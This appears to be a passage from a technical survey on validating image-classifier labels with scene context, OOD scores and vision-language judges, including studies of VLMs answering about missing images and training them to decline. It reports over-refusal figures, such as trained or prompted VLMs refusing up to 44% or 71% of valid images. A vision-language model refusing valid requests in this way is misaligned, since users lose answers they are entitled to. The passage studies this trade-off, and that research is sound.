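Newer networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on ImageNet objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds. They used the weights of ten classifiers to rank the pairings by how much the pasted object's category differed from that of the object originally in the background. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar, depending on the model. On a minority of backgrounds, mostly places built by people, accuracy instead rose as the categories became less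 similar.

ViT-B/16, which divides an image into patches, made some of these mistakes even though many patches favoured the correct object. Bersch and colleagues used the patches to re-rank the labels, which raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the images they had used to develop the method. Checking the object again may therefore help more than checking the scene, at least for this kind of mistake.

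Unlikely neighbours cause trouble too. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measure how typical a pair of objects is with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2%, and both together in 0.5%. The pair is 25 times as common as it would be by chance, and its NPMI is 0.61. An NPMI of 0 means the objects appear independently, and 1 means they always appear together.

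On real COCO photographs, the models scored between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points lower when an object had atypical neighbours. More training data did not reliably reduce this gap. OpenCLIP had the largest gap, at 11.0 points, compared with 9.5 for the original CLIP, although it had trained on about five times as many images.

Gairola and colleagues also generated pictures of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. A classifier built on DINOv3 found 98% of the target objects when they appeared alone, but only 67% when they appeared with these unlikely objects. People found 98.3% alone and 97.3% in the unlikely combinations. The combinations hardly affected people, probably because they were listing everything they could identify in uncluttered pictures, unlike in the earlier experiments. Training the network on pictures with unlikely objects pasted in reduced its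 drop to 3 points.

*ORIC* (2025) found that vision-language models have a similar weakness when asked whether an object that does not suit the scene is present.

### Counting the scene twice

A check that reuses associations the classifier has already relied on is not independent, and it can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose the appearance of the soap on the desk favours soap by 1,000 to 1. A classifier that applies the prior of 50 to 1 for a mouse once still favours soap, by 20 to 1. If the check treats this result as evidence from the object alone and applies the prior again, the odds become 2.5 to 1 for the mouse.

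One remedy is to base the first stage only on the object and the second only on its surroundings. But the first stage then could not use context to help recognize small and blurred objects.

### Looking for labels that do not fit

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, used context to detect adversarial perturbations. In their main example, small alterations make a network label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but the zebra crossing nearby still suggests a stop sign. Their method, SCEME, has four steps:

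1. An object detector proposes regions of the image and labels them.
2. A second network connects each region to all the others and to the whole scene, and uses them to update the region's features.
3. The system records the region's features along with numbers that describe how the other regions and the scene changed them. This record is the region's context profile.
4. An autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it, tries to rebuild the profile. Each category has its own autoencoder, trained on normal profiles of that category. If the one for the proposed label makes a large error, the system flags the region.

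On COCO photographs, SCEME detected perturbations that changed an object's label with an AUROC of 0.959. Without the numbers describing other regions' influence, it still reached 0.901. A simpler method based on which objects occur together reached 0.605. Much of the detection therefore came from the region's own features, which mix the object's appearance with some of its surroundings.

The next table shows how many of 1,000 altered stop signs SCEME caught, depending on how many unaltered regions it was allowed to flag by mistake.

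| Unaltered regions flagged | Altered signs caught | Caught using region features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

Explicit context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. Even rare false alarms add up, because a photograph contains many regions. COCO photographs contain 7.7 objects on average. With one region per object and independent errors, a 1% false alarm rate per region would produce at least one false alarm in about 7% of photographs, and a 10% rate would do so in more than half.

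SCEME can also flag the wrong object. In one photograph, a perturbation changed the label of a horse, and the system flagged the unaltered person beside it. Shasha Li and colleagues say this was rare. They measured false alarm rates on ordinary photographs, so those rates do not show how often SCEME would flag a genuine object in an unusual place.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, without judging whether the scene is plausible. Its score is the share of detections on which the two models agree about both location and label. Perturbed images scored much lower than clean ones. An elephant in a living room would pass if both models recognised it, but if both made the same mistake, the check would miss it.

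### False rejections in unusual scenes

Some systems are designed to detect real objects in the wrong place, and their results show which objects a context check might wrongly reject. Roy and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.980 for misplaced objects. This matches the best result in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022), which also reports tests of the method with less information.

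Their system compares two sets of probabilities for each object. One classifier sees only the object, while a second network also uses the labels, sizes and positions of its neighbours. If the first gives category k a probability of p_k and the second gives it q_k, the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

For the soap on the desk, the two predictions might give soap probabilities of 0.91 and 0.17, with the rest going to the mouse. The mismatch is then 1.33. If the second prediction gave soap a probability of 0.95, the mismatch would be 0.01.

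The test images contained COCO objects that had been enlarged or pasted into unsuitable scenes. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many of these objects the system would flag if its threshold accepted 95% of ordinary objects. The estimate assumes the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Information given to the system | AUROC | Misplaced objects flagged (estimate) |
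|---|---|---|
| True boxes and true labels | 0.980 | 90% |
| True boxes, predicted labels | 0.897 | 56% |
| Predicted boxes | 0.771 | 28% |

Higher scores are better here because the goal was to detect misplaced objects. But a system that refused every flagged label would reject many correct ones, and a more sensitive context check would make it reject more. On the simulated home images of Bomatter and colleagues, Acharya and colleagues' system scored only 0.709 even with the true boxes and labels, so a system that had learned what is normal in photographs was much less reliable in a new environment.

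Context checks also reject objects in ordinary photographs. For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs. They then trained three small vision-language models to judge whether an object's location, size and neighboring objects made sense. To measure false alarms, they ran these models on 2,000 unaltered photographs, counting every object as fitting its scene.

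| Test | Ordinary objects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Location | 8.6% |
| Size | 16.8% |
| Companions | 13.0% |

If the three tests made mistakes independently, a system that rejected every object that failed any test would reject about 34% of ordinary objects. Yang and colleagues left out the test of companions when they used context to help locate fake objects, because they wanted to avoid false positives. For example, if a picture contains only an apple and a traffic light, either could be the one that does not belong.

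Surroundings often fit many objects. Yang and colleagues trained another model to predict which object had originally been in a region of an altered photograph. Its first choice among 80 categories was right 16.3% of the time, and the right answer was in its top five 42.8% of the time. That is far better than guessing (1.25% and 6.25%), but a check that accepted only labels in the model's top five would reject more than half of the correct ones.

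### Images with no scene to check

An image of pure noise shows no setting, no neighbouring objects and no scale, so the scene prior is just the overall frequency of each category. The Bayesian calculation therefore provides no new reason to doubt the label "lion". The same is true of most fooling images, a tight crop of a face, and a product photographed against a white background.

A designer therefore has to decide what the check should do when context is missing. It could require support from the scene for a label, such as grass around a lion, or reject a label only when something in the scene contradicts it. The table shows how each rule would handle four images if it worked perfectly.

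| Image and proposed label | Demand support | Reject only contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Static, "lion" | Rejects (right) | Accepts (wrong) |
| Lion's face filling the picture, "lion" | Rejects (wrong) | Accepts (right) |
| Elephant in a living room, "elephant" | Rejects (wrong) | Rejects (wrong) |
| Fur seal on a beach, "sea lion" | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) |

Requiring the scene to support the label catches static, but only because it rejects every image without a visible setting. People could name most large objects without any surroundings, so a missing scene is weak evidence against a label. Neither rule helps with the fur seal, because a beach is just as plausible a setting for a sea lion. Telling the two apart requires a closer look at the animal.

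## Checking with a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) may be able to distinguish a fur seal from a sea lion, because its training data probably included photographs of both animals with their names. It can therefore compare a proposed label with words that are not on the classifier's list. Some VLMs only measure how well a phrase fits an image, while others write answers to questions, such as whether a photograph shows a sea lion.

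### Comparing an image with words

CLIP, a VLM from OpenAI, has two networks. One turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training makes each image's embedding similar to its caption's embedding and less similar to those of other captions. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

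Li and colleagues explain in their survey that this is enough to classify images without further training. The system writes a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" for each category and picks the one most similar to the image.

Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns this classifier into an OOD detector. It divides each similarity by a small constant called the temperature, applies softmax, and uses the largest probability as the familiarity score. Suppose the only categories are sea lion and dugong, and a photograph of a fur seal has similarities of 0.30 and 0.26 to them. With a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 30 and 26, and the score is 0.98. Similarities of 0.20 and 0.16 would give the same score, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

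*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports MCM's FPR@95 for CLIP and two newer models of the same type. The familiar images come from the 200-category version of ImageNet in the top three rows and from MNIST, a set of digits, in the bottom two.

| Unfamiliar images | CLIP | SigLIP2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 61.1% | 37.1% | 48.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 53.3% | 29.8% | 38.5% |
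| iNaturalist (far) | 6.0% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Letters, against digits | 10.3% | 80.1% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, against digits | 28.0% | 96.6% | 23.9% |

SigLIP2 is the best of the three on ImageNet and by far the worst on digits. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of unfamiliar images, and SigLIP2 does slightly worse than that at telling photographs from digits. Good results on ImageNet are therefore a poor reason to choose a model for a different task. Detection also depends on wording, and *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) found that changes to the text disrupted it more than changes to the images did.

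### Naming what the classifier lacks

MCM uses only the names of the classifier's own categories, which wastes much of what a VLM has learned. A method called NegLabel adds a long list of negative labels, which are names of things outside those categories. Its score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the classifier's categories:

S(x) = Σ_c exp(s_c/τ) / [Σ_c exp(s_c/τ) + Σ_m exp(n_m/τ)]

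Here s_c is the image's similarity to category c, n_m is its similarity to negative label m, and τ is the temperature. If the list includes "fur seal" and the photograph has a similarity of 0.32 to it, the score is 0.12 out of a possible 1, and the detector can reject the image. If the closest negative label is "walrus", with a similarity of 0.25, the score is 0.99 and the detector accepts the fur seal as a sea lion.

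NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps those least similar to the classifier's categories. This works well on far-OOD images. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel with a large CLIP model has an FPR@95 of 1.1% on iNaturalist, 21.8% on SUN's scene photographs, 31.8% on Places and 40.5% on Textures. The Places figure is probably too high, because many of those photographs contain ImageNet objects. On the harder NINCO images, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports 60.9% for its own way of choosing words.

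Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They started with 2,597 validation photographs that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 categories. They kept 655 that they could identify as something outside those categories, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. People had already accepted these photographs as examples of ImageNet categories, so the test is a poor guide to performance on typical unfamiliar images.

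EVA02-L, one of the strongest ordinary classifiers, accepted 65.0% of them with its best detector, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images. The table shows FPR@95 for VLMs with different lists of negative labels.

| Negative labels | Average of eight VLMs | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet words far from every category | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% | 64.6% |
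| About 20 close relatives of each category | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The true names of the 655 images' contents | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The list of close relatives also came from a language model, which named about 20 things that resemble each category. Adding the WordNet words to it made almost no difference. The last row requires the answers in advance, so it is not a usable detector. But it shows that the embeddings contain most of the information needed to reject these photographs, and that the detector fails mainly because it lacks the right word.

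This limit differs from the one that affected scores based on a classifier's own features, which could fail to capture the difference between a cat and a dog. A developer can add words without retraining anything. *NegAS* (2026) applies the same idea to object detectors, which have to reject unfamiliar objects in the background as well as unfamiliar images.

Fooling images remain a risk, since the dotted images fooled OpenCLIP. But those images rarely fooled other networks, so a pattern found by searching for images that fool the classifier may not fool the VLM, unless the search targets both models.

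### When the scores overlap

Rejecting unfamiliar images with a threshold requires their scores to differ enough from those of familiar ones. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, study this for a version of MCM that skips softmax and uses the largest similarity directly. Let γ be the average score of familiar images minus that of unfamiliar ones, and let ν be the sum of the two groups' variances. If γ is positive, they prove that

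AUROC ≥ γ² / (γ² + ν)

If the averages differ by 0.06 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.02, the AUROC is at least 0.82. If the averages differ by only 0.02, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.33, which is useless because random guessing gives 0.5.

Sekeh and Wisell call unfamiliar images "hard" when γ is small, and conclude that no threshold can reject them while keeping the familiar images. Their theorem is weaker than that. If familiar images average m and the gap is at most η, a threshold ℓ below m − η must accept at least this share of the unfamiliar images:

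(m − η − ℓ) / (1 − ℓ)

For an average of 0.27, a gap of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.22, this is only 4%. A small gap can also still allow separation. If every familiar image scored exactly 0.27 and every unfamiliar one 0.25, a threshold of 0.26 would separate them perfectly. Real scores vary much more than this, so a small gap is usually a bad sign, but separation depends as much on the spread of the scores as on the gap.

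The firmer limit applies when unfamiliar images fit the category names better on average than familiar ones do. If their average score were 0.06 higher, with the same standard deviations as before, the AUROC could not exceed 0.18, so the detector would usually rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

Sekeh and Wisell also show why a longer list of categories can weaken this detector. Adding a category name can raise an image's largest similarity but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the detector accepts at least as many unfamiliar images as before. Negative labels avoid this problem because similarity to them counts against acceptance.

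### Asking a VLM about a proposed label

Generative VLMs can check a label without a prepared list of alternatives. They pass the image's features to a language model, which generates an answer. In the simplest design, a detector proposes an object and the VLM checks whether it is present. *No Labels, No Problem* (2025) uses this design to produce training data. A detector with a low threshold proposes many boxes, and GPT-5-mini checks whether the main object in each box matches its label. The check sometimes fails when two objects of the same kind overlap.

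Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, measured how much such a judge helps and hurts. The task was to find the object that fits a description, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". A detector proposed 300 boxes, and a small trained network ranked them. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B then judged the five top-ranked boxes one at a time, answering true or false. The table shows how often the final choice was correct.

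| Descriptions | Ranking alone | With the VLM's judgement | Correct box in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of object | 78.7% | 73.5% | 97.3% |
| Many unfamiliar kinds of object | 45.1% | 58.7% | 75.7% |
| Requests that need reasoning | 39.0% | 48.9% | 73.6% |

The VLM made results worse where the first stage was strong and better where it was weak. An and colleagues had found the same pattern when a VLM checked ResNet-50's labels. A short period of training can change the result. After training on 24,000 examples, the same VLM picked the correct box from a list of the five 87.8% of the time on familiar kinds of object.

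Ma and colleagues also tested whether the VLM could tell when nothing in a photograph fitted the description. They took 30% of the descriptions from other photographs, and for these the right response was to refuse. A system that always answered was right 60.6% of the time, and a perfect check would have raised this to 90.6%. Asking the VLM a plain yes-or-no question first raised it to 84.1%, and a tuned threshold on its probability of answering "yes" raised it to 87.7%. The VLM had also proposed the boxes in this experiment, so the two stages were not independent.

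A small network trained for this check did slightly better, at 88.8%, but only on the kind of mismatch it had trained on. When descriptions had one altered detail, such as a changed colour, it rejected 33% to 38% of them, while the VLMs rejected 87% to 91% when asked for a yes-or-no answer. This is a good reason to prefer a general model when nobody knows what the unfamiliar images will look like.

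### Plausible objects and leading questions

A classifier's mistakes are seldom random, so the judge has to reject wrong labels that seem reasonable. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tested this on everyday photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that was present (a bat at a baseball game), a random absent object (a statue), and an absent object that often appears with the things in the picture (a baseball cap).

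They asked whether each object was present, and also asked a question that assumed the plausible but absent object was there, such as which logo appeared on the cap. The table shows the accuracy of three of the five models. In the last column, an answer counted as correct only if it pointed out that the object was missing.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Plausible absent | Taken for granted |
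|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

InternVL wrongly accepted 6% of random objects as present, but 35% of plausible ones. A test with random wrong labels would therefore make a VLM look much more reliable than it is. This weakness matters most when a classifier has guessed an object from its background, because the same background can mislead the VLM. It is also safer to ask "Is there a lion in this picture?" than "What is the lion doing?", which assumes there is a lion.

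### Does longer reasoning help?

Asking a VLM to reason step by step before answering has mixed effects. *OODBench* (2026) compares answers with and without this reasoning on familiar images and on an easier and a harder set of unusual ones. The next table shows error rates derived from its precision and recall figures, with "yes" as the positive answer. A wrong "yes" corresponds to accepting a bad label, and a wrong "no" to a false rejection.

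| Model and images | Wrong "yes", direct | Wrong "yes", reasoning | Wrong "no", direct | Wrong "no", reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, easier unusual | 20% | 15% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemini, harder unusual | 43% | 18% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, familiar | 21% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, easier unusual | 24% | 27% | 27% | 48% |

Reasoning cut Gemini's wrong acceptances by more than half on the harder images, with almost no downside, but nearly doubled its false rejections on the easier ones. It made GPT-4o worse in every respect. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones have had far more training in reasoning, so these results may not hold for them. They do show why accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate a judge. A system that sends only difficult images to the VLM could benefit from reasoning, even though reasoning would do harm on the easier ones.

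Better accuracy after reasoning also doesn't prove that the VLM examined the image more carefully. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that extended reasoning raised accuracy on visual questions even after they removed the images.

### Answers about images that are not there

Asadi and colleagues call a confident description of a missing image a mirage. They wrote questions about images in 20 fields, from medicine to everyday scenes, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the questions came with instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

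Gemini 3 Pro answered each medical question 200 times with the image missing, and it diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal results. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could produce an urgent diagnosis.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this problem. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six well-known benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. A small text-only model trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark beat all the leading VLMs on new questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contained enough clues to answer many of them without seeing the images.

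A vision-language model that checks a classifier's labels can easily score well without using the image. If 95% of the labels are correct, a model that always answers "yes" is right 95% of the time. Only its answers about wrong labels can show that it ignores the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, since answers that do not change cannot depend on what the image shows. A developer could do this by replacing the photograph with a black image or a different photograph and asking about the same label.

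### Matching the image to the question

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a detector that decides whether a VLM should answer a question. They tested it on 19,004 pairs of images and questions from ten fields, including X-rays, documents and photographs of text. They paired each question with its own image and with three images that made the pair invalid: another from the same field, one from a different field, and a black image.

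The detector uses a separate CLIP model, whose weights stay fixed:

1. It measures simple pixel statistics and rejects images that are blank or noise.
2. CLIP divides the image into small patches and processes them layer by layer. After each layer, the detector compares every patch with the question and averages the ten highest similarities.
3. It averages these values over the early layers and over the late ones. It also computes the gain (late minus early) and the slope, which is the trend across all layers.
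4. It combines the results with CLIP's ordinary similarity between the whole image and the question: score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope. It lets the VLM answer if the score is high enough.

The idea is that patches relevant to the question should match it better and better as CLIP processes them. For example, a valid image might have a final similarity of 0.27, an early average of 0.08, a late average of 0.20 and a slope of 0.01. Its gain, the late average minus the early one, is 0.12, and its score is 0.20. An unrelated image with corresponding values of 0.15, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.003 scores 0.11.

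Miah and colleagues define the mirage rate as the number of invalid inputs a model answers divided by the total number of inputs. Three-quarters of the inputs were invalid, so a model that answers everything has a mirage rate of 75%. The 14 VLMs they tested had rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The detector lowered the rate to 7.5%, which means it accepted 10% of the invalid inputs (7.5 / 75).

It correctly sorted 83.5% of all inputs into valid, unrelated and blank. It wrongly accepted 7.5%, and the other 9.0% were either valid questions that it refused or unrelated and blank images that it confused with each other. Valid questions made up a quarter of the inputs, so it refused at most 36% of them.

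The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. Miah and colleagues also asked each VLM to classify the input itself before answering. The table shows the published figures converted into shares of invalid and valid inputs.

| System | Invalid accepted, answering freely | Invalid accepted, with a check | Valid refused, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, classifying first | 76% | 15% | 3% |
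| GPT-5.4, classifying first | 97% | 24% | 2% |
| Kimi-K3, classifying first | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| Layer-wise detector | – | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with the full ensemble | 76% | 8% | 22% |

The full ensemble, which combines the detector's measurements with the VLM's own classification, accepts the fewest invalid inputs. But asking a strong VLM about the input first prevents most wrong acceptances while refusing very few valid questions. Weaker models benefit less, and BLIP2 still accepted every invalid input. The figures for answering freely may be too high, because the test counted any answer that expressed no doubt, which could include a correct description of the wrong image.

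Tracking the similarity across layers adds little to using the final similarity alone. A simple classifier that used only the final similarity and the check for blanks was 82.1% accurate and had a mirage rate of 7.7%. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the final similarity separated valid from invalid inputs better than the layer-wise score did (AUROC 0.908 compared with 0.880).

The detector's main weakness is images of the right kind with the wrong content. Its AUROC was 0.905 for images from a different field but 0.740 for images from the same field. On one set of chest X-rays it was 0.497, no better than guessing. X-rays of different patients match a question about pneumonia roughly equally well, much as photographs of fur seals and sea lions both match the phrase "sea lion".

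Checking the VLM's answers for consistency does not solve this. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers to each question from one VLM and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, but this measure reached an AUROC of only 0.606.

The VLM's internal activity may be more useful. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could often identify mirage-like answers from this activity, even when the VLM had received an image. They suggest that some mirages come from guessing based on the question and others from an internal representation of a false image. But they labelled an answer mirage-like if the VLM gave nearly the same one without the image, so the label would also include answers that the VLM read from the image but could have guessed.

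### Training a VLM to decline

Standard training does little to teach a VLM to refuse to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the question largely predicts the answer, the best model that ignores the image has an average training penalty only slightly higher than the best model that uses it. Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time and the image always settles it. The best model that ignores the image then has an average penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.69 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Ordinary training sets also contain no missing or mismatched images, so they don't teach the model how to handle them.

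Their method, TIDE, first adjusts the connection between the image network and the language model so that each question matches its own image better than four others. It then trains the language model on every question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field, and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when it is given the right image and to decline when it is given any of the others.

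Ahmed and colleagues trained ten VLMs in 15 runs, repeating some with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, the share of invalid inputs that produced a mirage fell after training from 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181. These rates count only invalid inputs, so the comparable figure for the layer-wise detector is 0.10, not 0.075. The AI judge that scored the answers labeled many responses as mirages when people did not, so the true rates are probably lower.

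The next table shows averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input and mistake | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image, mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another field, mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same field, mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid image, refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training nearly eliminated the easy mistakes, but the VLM still accepted about a quarter of the wrong images from the right field. False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs. The run with the lowest mirage rate of all, 0.029 on InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9% after.

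The improvement required training on the wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen only on valid images, its mirage rate rose from 0.447 to 0.964. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images gave a rate of 0.773, while training on all four kinds of image lowered the rate to 0.061. Randomly chosen wrong images worked as well as carefully matched ones.

A separate check can prevent mirages as well as training does. A threshold on SigLIP's similarity lowered the untrained Qwen's mirage rate to 0.060 and led to refusals for 25.8% of valid images. One of the trained models had the same mirage rate and refused 29.2%, but it answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% compared with 38.4%). Asking the untrained model to classify the input first lowered the mirage rate to 0.008 but made it refuse 71.4% of valid images, far more than the leading models refused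 in the tests by Miah and colleagues. How well this request works evidently depends on the VLM and the wording.

The two studies tested only black images and real images that didn't match the question, not static or fooling images. Ahmed and colleagues also tested blurred images that did match their questions. The share of these that the trained model refused rose from 29.2% to 63.0% as the blur increased. Some images may have become too blurred for the question to be answered, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct.
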